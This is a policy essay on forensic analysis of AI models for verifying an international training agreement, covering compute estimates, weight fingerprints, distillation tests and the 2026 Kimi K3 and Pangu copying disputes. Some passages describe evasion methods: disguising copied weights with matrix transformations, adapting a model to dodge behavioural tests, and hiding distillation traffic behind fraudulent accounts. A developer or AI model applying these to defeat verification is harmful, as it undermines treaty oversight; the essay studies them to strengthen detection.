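# Who should run forensic analysis of AI models under an international agreement: national intelligence services or an international secretariat?

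## What model forensics can show, and who could do it

Model forensics means examining a finished AI model to infer how its developer made it. Analysts try to establish how much computation the training took, what data went into it, and whether the model was derived from an earlier one. The evidence comes from the model's answers or from its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and study its inner workings. So far, people have used these methods mostly in disputes where one developer suspects another of copying a model and presenting it as new. An international agreement on AI training would give the methods a second use, checking whether developers comply.

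Such an agreement might cap the size of training runs or oblige states to declare them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, argue that governments are more likely to accept rules they can reliably verify. They want verifiers to be able to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs, such as runs that pass a computation threshold or use forbidden data. Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment and heat but cannot show what ran inside. Power readings give only a rough idea of how much computing took place. The trained model is one of the few traces of a run that may later leave the data centre. Examining it would supplement human sources such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates as likely to work for a wide range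 of claims.

The candidates for reading the forensic evidence and deciding what it proves are national intelligence services, an international secretariat (the permanent technical staff of a treaty organisation, who answer to all its members) and independent analysts. The choice between them matters mainly because the evidence is often open to interpretation.

### Computation: one number in the file, one missing

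Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the model 1 trillion parameters, or individual weights. The model is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token (a word or a fragment of one) through only a few of many specialised blocks, so only 32 billion parameters are active for a given token. An analyst who has the files can count both the total and the active parameters, but may not have the training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues observe in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) that developers commonly publish weights without the data.

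Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. A standard rule estimates it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Running one token through a model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) uses this rule and calls it standard practice. The rule also matches a European Commission example reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Multiplying six operations by the example model's 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens gives the reported 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

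Now suppose an agreement set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a ceiling of the kind that draft agreements contain. With 32 billion active parameters, the result depends entirely on the number of tokens:

| Training tokens | Training compute | Position against a 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion (hypothetical) | 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP | just below |
| 5.2 trillion (break-even) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | at the limit |
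| 15.5 trillion (developer's figure) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about three times over |

The number of active parameters can be worked out from the structure of the files, but the number of training tokens isn't recorded in them. The figure of 15.5 trillion comes from the technical report and from the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*, a page of text beside the download. If the company had written 5 trillion instead, the model would look legal even though its weights were the same.

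This ambiguity is realistic. Moonshot AI later built Kimi K2.5 by training the K2 base model on roughly 15 trillion additional tokens of text and images, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*. If the active parameter count stayed the same, total training compute roughly doubled, to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with almost no change in file size. A model's performance is some evidence of how much compute was used, since more training usually improves a model, but better data and algorithms do too. *Kimi K2* reports that the model's training algorithm got more out of each token.

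Without the weights, the number of active parameters, the other factor in the formula, is also uncertain. When Moonshot AI introduced the much larger Kimi K3 in 2026 and had not yet released its weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that it had 50 billion active parameters. The company's technical report, as cited in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), gives 104 billion. Relying on the earlier estimate would have understated the training compute by about half. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates parameter counts without the weights, from how many obscure facts a model knows. For four Kimi models of 1 trillion parameters, its estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 times the true size. That is respectable for a method that relies only on questions put to the model, but it estimates total parameters, and the formula needs active ones.

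It is also unclear which computation an agreement should count. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* counts a token twice if the model sees it twice, and adds the computation used to generate text for the model's own training. It also includes distillation, which is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher processes every training token at two operations per active parameter, so a teacher with three times the student's active parameters uses as much computation as the student's own training. The student's parameter count does not reflect this computation, and if a treaty left it out, developers would have an incentive to shift work to the teacher.

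### Ancestry

Developers seldom train a model from scratch, so a limit on training raises the question of what a model inherits from earlier ones. The European Union has already faced this question. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the EU's guidelines treat models as general-purpose AI if they took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, images or video, with exceptions for specialised models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes an indicative test under which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Another company that had trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion more tokens would have easily exceeded that threshold. A regulator applying such a rule to an uncooperative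 developer must first establish which model was the original.

Analysts could use two kinds of evidence, watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is a signal that a developer places in a model's outputs to recognise them later, so it works only if the developer added it in advance. A fingerprint is a statistical pattern in a model's weights or outputs that arises during ordinary training. Analysts use it to test whether one model was derived from another.

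Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, present a fingerprint called GhostSpec. It uses the attention weights, which govern how strongly each token in a text influences the others. Comparing these weights directly is risky, because someone who wants to hide a copy can multiply one matrix by some transformation C and its partner by the inverse. The model then behaves exactly as before while the raw numbers look different. GhostSpec multiplies the partners together first, and the disguise cancels out:

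(W_o C⁻¹)(C W_v) = W_o W_v

The method then extracts each product's singular values, a list of numbers that measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Further training changes the largest values very little. Finally, the method compares the lists layer by layer, allowing for layers that someone has added or removed.

The test set contained 55 pairs of models, all built around two models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. Two versions of the method reached F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true relatives found, and 1 is perfect. The test conditions favoured the method, because Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off scores that worked best on the same 55 pairs. They then kept the cut-offs fixed and tried 12 new pairs, built around models of 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. They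 got all 12 right, which is better evidence, though in one pair the weaker version gave an unrelated model a score of 0.6097, just below the cut-off of 0.61.

The sample also provides little evidence about rare errors, because fewer than twenty of the original 55 pairs were unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence. Its tool, which combines four published fingerprints, traced all 13 derived models to the right parent and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without an error, which is near 3% for 107 trials. The upper limit is higher here because the same few models recur across the comparisons, so the trials are not independent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) computes exact probabilities that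 two models would look this similar if their developers had trained them separately. It identified every related pair among 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models. However, the probabilities are exact only under certain assumptions about architecture and training, and the version of the test that resists deliberate disguise does not provide exact probabilities.

None of these weight-based tests would catch distillation, because a student model has its own weights from the start and only imitates the teacher's answers. Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as invisible to every method that compares weights. Investigators would have to compare the models' behaviour instead. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for multiple-choice questions on which a model firmly prefers a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks, and put 40 of them to the suspect model. Across 770 pairs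 of models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the test found 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The pairs included some distilled models. But the test assumes that whoever runs the suspect model has not adapted it to evade the questions, and a state with something to hide might do so. However, Wang and colleagues tried to train a small model to lose its own fingerprint and found this hard to do without damaging the model.

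The accuser can also cheat. *SELF* (2025) shows that in some tests, the person running them can choose inputs that make unrelated models look related, so it matters who runs the tests and whether anyone else can repeat the result.

### Training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular example was in a model's training data, property inference tries to recover overall features of that data, and dataset inference links a model to a known dataset. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) defines these methods and warns that a language model used as an analyst may guess the right dataset because that dataset is popular, so a correct answer does not prove that the model interpreted anything in the weights.

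*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of the training mixture. The method needs both the model under examination and the base model from which its developer started. It samples 15 points along a line between the two sets of weights as a stand-in for the unpublished training history. At each point, it measures how strongly training on sample texts from each candidate category would have moved the model in the direction it actually went. A small neural network, trained on other mixtures with known proportions, converts those measurements into estimated shares.

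Huang and colleagues tested this on BERT and GPT-2 Small, two old models with a little over a hundred million parameters each. They used four collections of text, such as news articles in four subject categories, and 40 mixtures of each. The average error per category was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. An error of 0.104 means that the estimate for a category is off by about ten percentage points, so the GPT-2 Small result is only modestly better than guessing. The analysts also knew the base model and could draw samples from the source of the training data, and each training set held just 5,000 examples. Huang and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

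Morris and colleagues need less information. They know the base model and the training procedure but have none of the original data, and they search a large public collection for texts that would move the base model towards the final one. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on their selection reached 80% accuracy, against 65% for randomly chosen texts and 88% for the real data. The method did worse on encyclopaedia entries (60% against 88%) and film reviews (64% against 81%). The models ranged from 355 million to 3 billion parameters. The drawback for a treaty is that the method finds a working substitute for the training data, not necessarily the texts the developer used. A state accused of training on forbidden material could point this out.

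Results with images can look stronger. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict from a model's weights whether a given class of images was in its training set, with 79% to 97% accuracy depending on the type of model. But these are small vision models, and all the models within each group share a common ancestor.

That last condition recurs throughout this work because the methods measure how far a model has moved from a known starting point. They therefore suit fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. The original training of a model like Kimi K2 starts from random numbers, which an inspector would not have. Methods such as WARP also estimate only the shares of different data in the training mixture, and those shares can be identical whether a developer used 5 trillion tokens or 15.5 trillion. Even a perfect estimate would not show whether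 the developer had kept to the compute limit.

### What a flag is worth

Even if these methods improve, most of the models they flag could be compliant if an agreement covers many models and few break the rules. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 of 200 models break the rules, and that a test flags 90% of violators and 5% of compliant models. On average, it would flag 1.8 violators and 9.9 compliant models, so a government that treated each flag as proof would be wrong about five times out of six.

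The problem arises because violations are rare, and it would persist even with quite a good test. If the false alarm rate fell to 1%, there would still be about as many false flags as true ones. Running a second test on the flagged models helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. At the original rates, about three quarters of the models that fail both would be real violators. Two fingerprints that draw on the same attention weights may well be wrong about the same models. Errors in a whistleblower's report or a purchase record are more likely to be independent.

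Bin Adil and Aamir treat a false accusation as the worst failure their tool could produce, and they word its results as statistical consistency with descent from a given model, not as an accusation. Zhang and colleagues write that their scores should not be the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

### Four jobs

Verification involves four separate jobs, and different people can do them.

Collecting data means obtaining the model's weights, its answers, the developer's records or power readings. Anyone can do this for an open-weight model, but for an unreleased one it requires the owner's consent, a treaty right or espionage.

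Analysing the data means running the fingerprint test or the compute formula, choosing the comparison models and setting the cut-off. These choices affect the result, as the comparison of 0.6097 with 0.61 shows. Someone must also decide whether to publish the method, since a developer who knows the test can train a model to evade it.

The analyst then has to state a technical finding that says what the evidence shows and with how much uncertainty. For Kimi K2, the finding might be that the model has 32 billion active parameters, that its training compute exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP if the developer used more than 5.2 trillion tokens, and that the developer reports using 15.5 trillion.

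A compliance judgement is a decision about whether a state has broken the agreement. It depends on the technical finding, but also on questions that technical analysis cannot settle. Some concern how to count computation, such as whether a teacher model's computation counts towards a model distilled from it, or an ancestor's towards its descendants. Others are whether a government is responsible for a company that misreported its tokens, and how sure other states must be before they act. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) shows how goals as broad as safety or international norms might become rules about models, data and code. Some judgement will always be needed, but negotiators can reduce it by making those rules more precise.

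### Three candidates

National intelligence services would bring national technical means, a state's own ways of monitoring other states without their help. Wasil and colleagues include satellite observation, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence among these. A service might also obtain weights that a developer never released, and could compare the forensic result with intercepted messages or shipping records. But a service works for one government, which decides what to share. Other states may receive a conclusion without the data behind it, because the data would reveal how the service obtained it.

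A secretariat would rely on what members had agreed to hand over and on the inspections the treaty allowed. The familiar model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan its visits. A secretariat for AI could apply one published procedure to every member's models and give all members the same results. It would answer to all members, including the inspected state. It would also need to persuade that state to give international staff access to weights that rivals want.

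Independent analysts include university groups, companies and individuals. Commercial satellite images have already given such analysts a role in arms control. Wasil and colleagues mention the Open Nuclear Network, a non-state group that used these images to report new tunnelling and drilling at China's nuclear test site. Model forensics takes even fewer resources. Bin Adil and Aamir list no institution, and their tool checks a model of 7 billion parameters in about two minutes on a laptop, reading a few hundred megabytes at most. Anyone who doubts the result can rerun the check. But independent analysts have no right to see weights that a developer keeps private, and no government has to respond to what they publish.

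## The Kimi K3 accusation of 2026: a finding by one government

In July 2026 the United States government accused Moonshot AI of building its new model Kimi K3 partly by copying an American one. No international agreement covered the matter, and no outside body had a say in it. American companies and agencies collected the evidence, and American officials announced the conclusions.

### The accusation and the replies

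Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, the company presented K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters but conceded that it still trailed two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, notes that K3 attracted attention because it came close to the leading American systems even though Moonshot had comparatively little computing power.

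In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had already made the general accusation that Chinese developers were distilling American models. He also argued that the abilities of models built this way might not last, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on theft. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) quotes him as saying that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day, in a post on X, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He added that Moonshot had acquired servers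 with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese firms. Kratsios said the likely purpose was to train AI models, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026).

Kratsios did not explain how the government knew that K3 came from Fable. Other officials repeated the charge of theft. On the day of Kratsios's post, however, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

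Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop before its article appeared, but one Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked on X that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable's public release and K3's launch. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his reply along with posts by AI experts who called the accusation political and reckless. Some of these experts also pointed out that no one holds copyright in a model's output. This argument concerns whether distillation is theft and leaves open whether Moonshot did it.

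The Chinese government's first direct response came from its Ministry of Commerce, in a statement that CSET published in translation as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said that the accusations lacked any evidence or legal basis, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that the American position was a double standard. It promised to take all necessary measures against actions that harmed Chinese interests, but asked for more dialogue on AI, in line with what the two heads of state had agreed.

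By the time the weights were due, the debate had moved on to whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models altogether (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Bessent wrote that sanctions and additions to the Commerce Department's Entity List were "on the table". Listing a laboratory would effectively bar Americans from accessing its models without a licence.

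### What came out later

In August eight researchers from seven institutions published a paper on whether Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, might have trained models on the hidden reasoning of American models. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the eight, told The Stack that the team had only asked the models questions and had no proof, though its findings were consistent with distillation.

On 8 September, just under seven weeks after Kratsios's post, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, and that the targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The advisory also lists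 which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the most detailed public account the US government had given.

The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the companies' conduct, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that they treated the scale of the activity as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy. Under a treaty between states, what Beijing knew could matter more than any technical finding about K3. An intelligence service has the most to offer on that question but is also least able to show its sources for it.

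Anthropic published its own new figures in September. On 30 September OpenAI, which had earlier been cautious, alleged that Moonshot had distilled models on a wide scale, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

### Who could check the evidence

Four kinds of evidence could support the accusation, and different people are in a position to check each of them.

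| Evidence | Who holds it | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | The American developers | Anyone they admit, or a government with legal power to demand the logs |
| Intelligence on chips | US agencies | Partly, the sellers and operators of the servers and the Thai authorities |
| Watermarks in outputs | The developer that planted them | Anyone to whom the developer gives the means of detection |
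| K3's weights | Moonshot, then anyone who downloads them | Anyone with hardware large enough to run the model |

The most detailed public evidence has come from the access logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools. Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

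This is good evidence about who sent the requests. But Anthropic published it more than four months before Fable became available, so it cannot show that Moonshot distilled Fable. It also does not cover K3 or trace any of the exchanges into a finished model. Anthropic gave totals and described its methods but did not release the logs, so a Chinese expert who doubted the attribution could not re-examine the underlying evidence.

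Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report, bears more directly on K3. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. Anthropic says that over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic also says Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its models. If Anthropic is right, this was distillation by any definition. But Moonshot may have used some of the 23 million exchanges only to serve customers, not to train its models.

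However, the September report does not support the specific claim that Moonshot copied Fable. Most of the relayed requests went to Opus, a less capable class of Claude models, and Anthropic describes the campaigns it detected after February as aimed at Opus-class models. The only attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), which gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic presents its cases as examples, so Moonshot may have used Fable as well. But Anthropic owns Fable, and the long account of Moonshot's conduct it published two months after the accusation concerned a different model.

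Logs are also hard to hand over. By Anthropic's account, the relayed requests contained live passwords from Chinese companies and surveillance footage uploaded by a user probably linked to the Chinese military. A company could not publish such logs, but it could let a small group of inspectors read them in confidence. Moonshot's customers would least want those inspectors to come from an agency of the rival government.

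CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes smuggling chips and remotely using foreign hardware as two ways Chinese developers try to make up for a shortage of computing power. Kratsios's separate claim about chips fits that pattern. Model forensics could do less to test this claim than any other part of his accusation, because a model's weights do not show which chips were used to train it. Sales records, customs data, informants and intercepted messages might show that. Other governments could check some of these sources if Washington told them which data centre in Thailand to look at.

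Bessent's claim about "watermarks" is the hardest to assess. Detecting a watermark that an American developer had deliberately planted would be strong evidence. But Bessent may have used the word loosely, for phrases or response patterns that Chinese models share with American ones. Those are much weaker evidence, since models can pick them up from AI-written text on the internet. Nobody outside the government can tell which kind of evidence it has without knowing which developer's signal it found, in which models and by what test.

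K3's weights are the only evidence on the list that the accuser does not control. They are of limited use here because comparing weights does not reveal distillation. Analysts would have to compare K3's answers with Claude's instead. Zhang and colleagues developed one way to do this, a test of shared wrong answers, but they tried it on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and K3 has 200 times as many.

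Having the weights would still help because of the relaying that Anthropic describes. Someone who questioned Kimi through Moonshot's service might have received answers from Claude and wrongly concluded that Kimi had learned to imitate it. Running the downloaded model on one's own machines ensures that the answers come from Kimi.

### Could Moonshot have done it in 15 days?

Xian's joke contains a serious argument, and the Ministry of Commerce made a similar one. By Xian's account, Fable became public on 1 July, and K3 followed about two weeks later. Two weeks is almost certainly too short for the original training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If Kratsios meant that Moonshot built K3 from the ground up on Fable's outputs, he was almost certainly wrong.

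Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the final stage of training, which is much shorter than the earlier ones but adds many of a model's abilities. Two weeks is enough to collect data for that stage. At the average rate that Anthropic reports for Moonshot between May and July, it would have collected nearly 4 million exchanges in 15 days. Anthropic attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days. Chinese developers can also change targets quickly. According to the February report, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Moonshot would still have needed to process the answers, train on them and test the result before the launch, so Fable's contribution was probably small if there was one. The dates don't rule out that Moonshot distilled Opus, which was available well before July.

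Moonshot's training records could settle much of this. A saved copy of K3 from before 1 July that performed about as well as the released model would show that Fable had added little. Nobody had the right to ask for one, and Moonshot had little reason to volunteer one, since the same records might show how much it had taken from Opus.

### An argument from K3's weak spot

On 23 July, the day after Kratsios's post, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published test results for K3. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers K3's ability to attack computer systems.

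One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model can progress from triggering a flaw to taking control of the program. K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

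The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it is capable of the attack but not reliably. UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to some of their usual tests. They made no finding about where K3's abilities came from.

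Others drew that inference. The Decoder suggests that K3 does well on general tests but badly on cyberattacks because Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about hacking, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain little advanced hacking material. The American models were tested with those safeguards switched off, which revealed skills that an outsider could hardly have copied.

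A developer that spent little effort on hacking skills would also leave this gap. The gap is useful evidence of distillation only if distilled models show it much more often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of distilled models have this weakness and so do 60% of models trained without distillation. An analyst who initially put the chance of distillation at 50% should then raise it to about 57%. To reach a firmer conclusion, the analyst would need to know how common the weakness is among strong models trained without distillation. Other Chinese models are a poor comparison group, because the American agencies accuse most of their developers of distillation as well. GLM-5.2, for example, scored below K3 on both tests, but its developer, Z.ai, is among those accused.

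Anthropic's own research is also evidence against the explanation. The company found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities, such as hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about them, because general reasoning carries over from one subject to another. If so, distillation should have narrowed K3's gap somewhat. Even if the explanation is right, it does not show that Fable was the source, because answers from Opus or any other model with similar safeguards would leave the same gap.

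### CAISI as a national evaluator

Testing K3 was routine work for CAISI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study and publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The plan also directs it to assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether foreign systems contain security weaknesses or spread foreign influence. This mandate covers what Chinese models can do and what risks they bring, but it does not include establishing how a developer trained them.

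CAISI's technical work is careful. For the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published in May, the staff ran the model on cloud-based chips and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results, to make sure they had set it up correctly. They used nine benchmarks, chosen in advance so that they could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. CAISI then combined the scores by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions:

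probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated both from the models' results, giving equal weight to each of the five subject areas it tested. After conversion to a more familiar scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model looked as good as American models that were only two months old. An outside evaluator is useful because developers can choose benchmarks that favor their own models, and a treaty body would want to work much as CAISI did.

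It would have more trouble with CAISI's position. Some of the benchmarks are private, including one in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. That stops developers from training for the test, but it also stops DeepSeek from checking its score of 44%. CAISI is also the American AI industry's main point of contact in the government. When CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation was announced in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the report showed American AI dominating and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may still be sound, but a Chinese official would have an easy reason to dismiss them. The British government was also behind the K3 evaluation, which helps a little, though Britain is a close American ally.

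### How well the national route worked

The best argument for leaving this work to national governments is that they can move quickly, have sources no secretariat could match, and can act on what they find. Kratsios accused Moonshot six days after K3 appeared, and the joint evaluation took seven days. An international secretariat might have needed that long to agree on who should examine the model. The United States could also draw on intelligence about servers in Thailand and on the logs of American companies, which already share some of what they find with the authorities. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably be slower to open their records to an organisation with Chinese staff. A government can also impose sanctions without the consent of the accused state, which would be a member of any treaty body and could try to block a finding there.

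The K3 case only partly supports the argument about speed. The capability tests were fast and came with numbers and methods. The accusation was fast because it came without evidence, and the fuller account took another seven weeks. In a crisis, a government might reasonably act on a warning it cannot yet explain, but nothing about K3 required that, since the model was already in public use and its weights were due within days whatever the US government said.

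The strongest public support for the accusation came from a private company's logs rather than from secret sources, and those logs pointed to Opus, not Fable. US agencies may well have better evidence about Fable that they cannot reveal. But a third country deciding in July whether to believe the United States had only Kratsios's word, and by September it could see that the most detailed company report differed somewhat from the US account. The United States got the general charge right but may have named the wrong model, a mistake that would make other governments less likely to believe its next accusation.

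Officials do have this freedom to act, but it tempts them to announce a verdict before anyone has agreed on the rule. American officials accept ordinary distillation but object to covert, large-scale distillation, a distinction they drew themselves in the same week that they accused Moonshot of the second kind. Fedasiuk argues that Washington should punish the fraud (false identities, stolen payment cards) and leave distillation alone. That would be much easier for the government, because account records can prove fraud without evidence of what went into K3. This approach wouldn't work for an agreement that limited training, because the dispute would be about what went into the model.

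## Independent analysts: the Pangu and Composer disputes

A year before the Kimi K3 accusation, outsiders made a similar charge against another Chinese developer and published their measurements. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that Huawei had built the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, an open-weight model from its Chinese rival Alibaba. Anyone could download both models and repeat the group's comparison.

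### What HonestAGI measured

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, looked at the four attention matrices in each layer of a model (query, key, value and output). For each matrix they calculated σ, the standard deviation of its entries, which measures how widely the numbers spread. A model with 40 layers therefore yields four sequences of 40 values. They rescaled each sequence:

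z = (σ − average σ across layers) / standard deviation of σ across layers

This removes the overall size of the weights and keeps only how their spread varies from layer to layer. Finally, they correlated the two models' sequences, stretching the shorter one if the models had different numbers of layers. A correlation of 1 means the sequences have exactly the same shape.

For Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 (query), 0.928 (key), 0.939 (value) and 0.973 (output), averaging 0.927. Most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model, which means copying parts of an ordinary model into the many experts of a larger one and then training the larger model further. As a check, the group examined a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own and found that the pattern had largely survived. It found that Pangu resembled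 Qwen 2.5 14B in the feed-forward layers as well as the attention matrices.

The paper had visible problems. Nine of the 14 models it lists belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so it had few examples of how similar two independent models can look. The group called the chance of a coincidence extremely low but never calculated it. It gave Pangu's training length as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. It also wrote that Pangu's main contributors probably knew of their misconduct, which no measurement of weights could show.

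### Huawei's answer

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had not trained Pangu on top of another manufacturer's model. It also pointed to innovations in the architecture and said Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips.

Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), presents a distinctive way of grouping the experts to counter a model's tendency to use some far more than others. But this does little to answer the accusation, because upcycling always changes the architecture. A developer could invent a new arrangement of experts and still fill it with weights taken from another model.

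HonestAGI had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Huawei said it followed open-source licences and marked other developers' code as the licences required. This explanation is plausible, since developers routinely reuse the code that runs a model without taking the weights.

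As with K3, copies saved during training would have been much better evidence, but nobody had the authority to ask for them. If Huawei had started from random numbers, the earliest copies would look nothing like Qwen. If it had upcycled Qwen, they would look more like Qwen than the finished model does.

### The same test on unrelated models

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied HonestAGI's measure to 27 pairs of models from different developers. Five pairs scored higher than Pangu and Qwen had. The highest score, 0.956, was for Meta's Llama 2 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. More than half the pairs scored above 0.7, the top of the range HonestAGI had reported for most of its comparisons.

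| Models compared | Pairs | Score on HonestAGI's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Different developers | 27 | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| Same series, mostly different sizes | 10 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| A base model and a version trained further from it | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B (HonestAGI's figure) | 1 | 0.927 |

The scores are probably high because the spread of the weights often changes gradually with depth. Any two curves that drift in the same direction will correlate strongly, whatever their origin.

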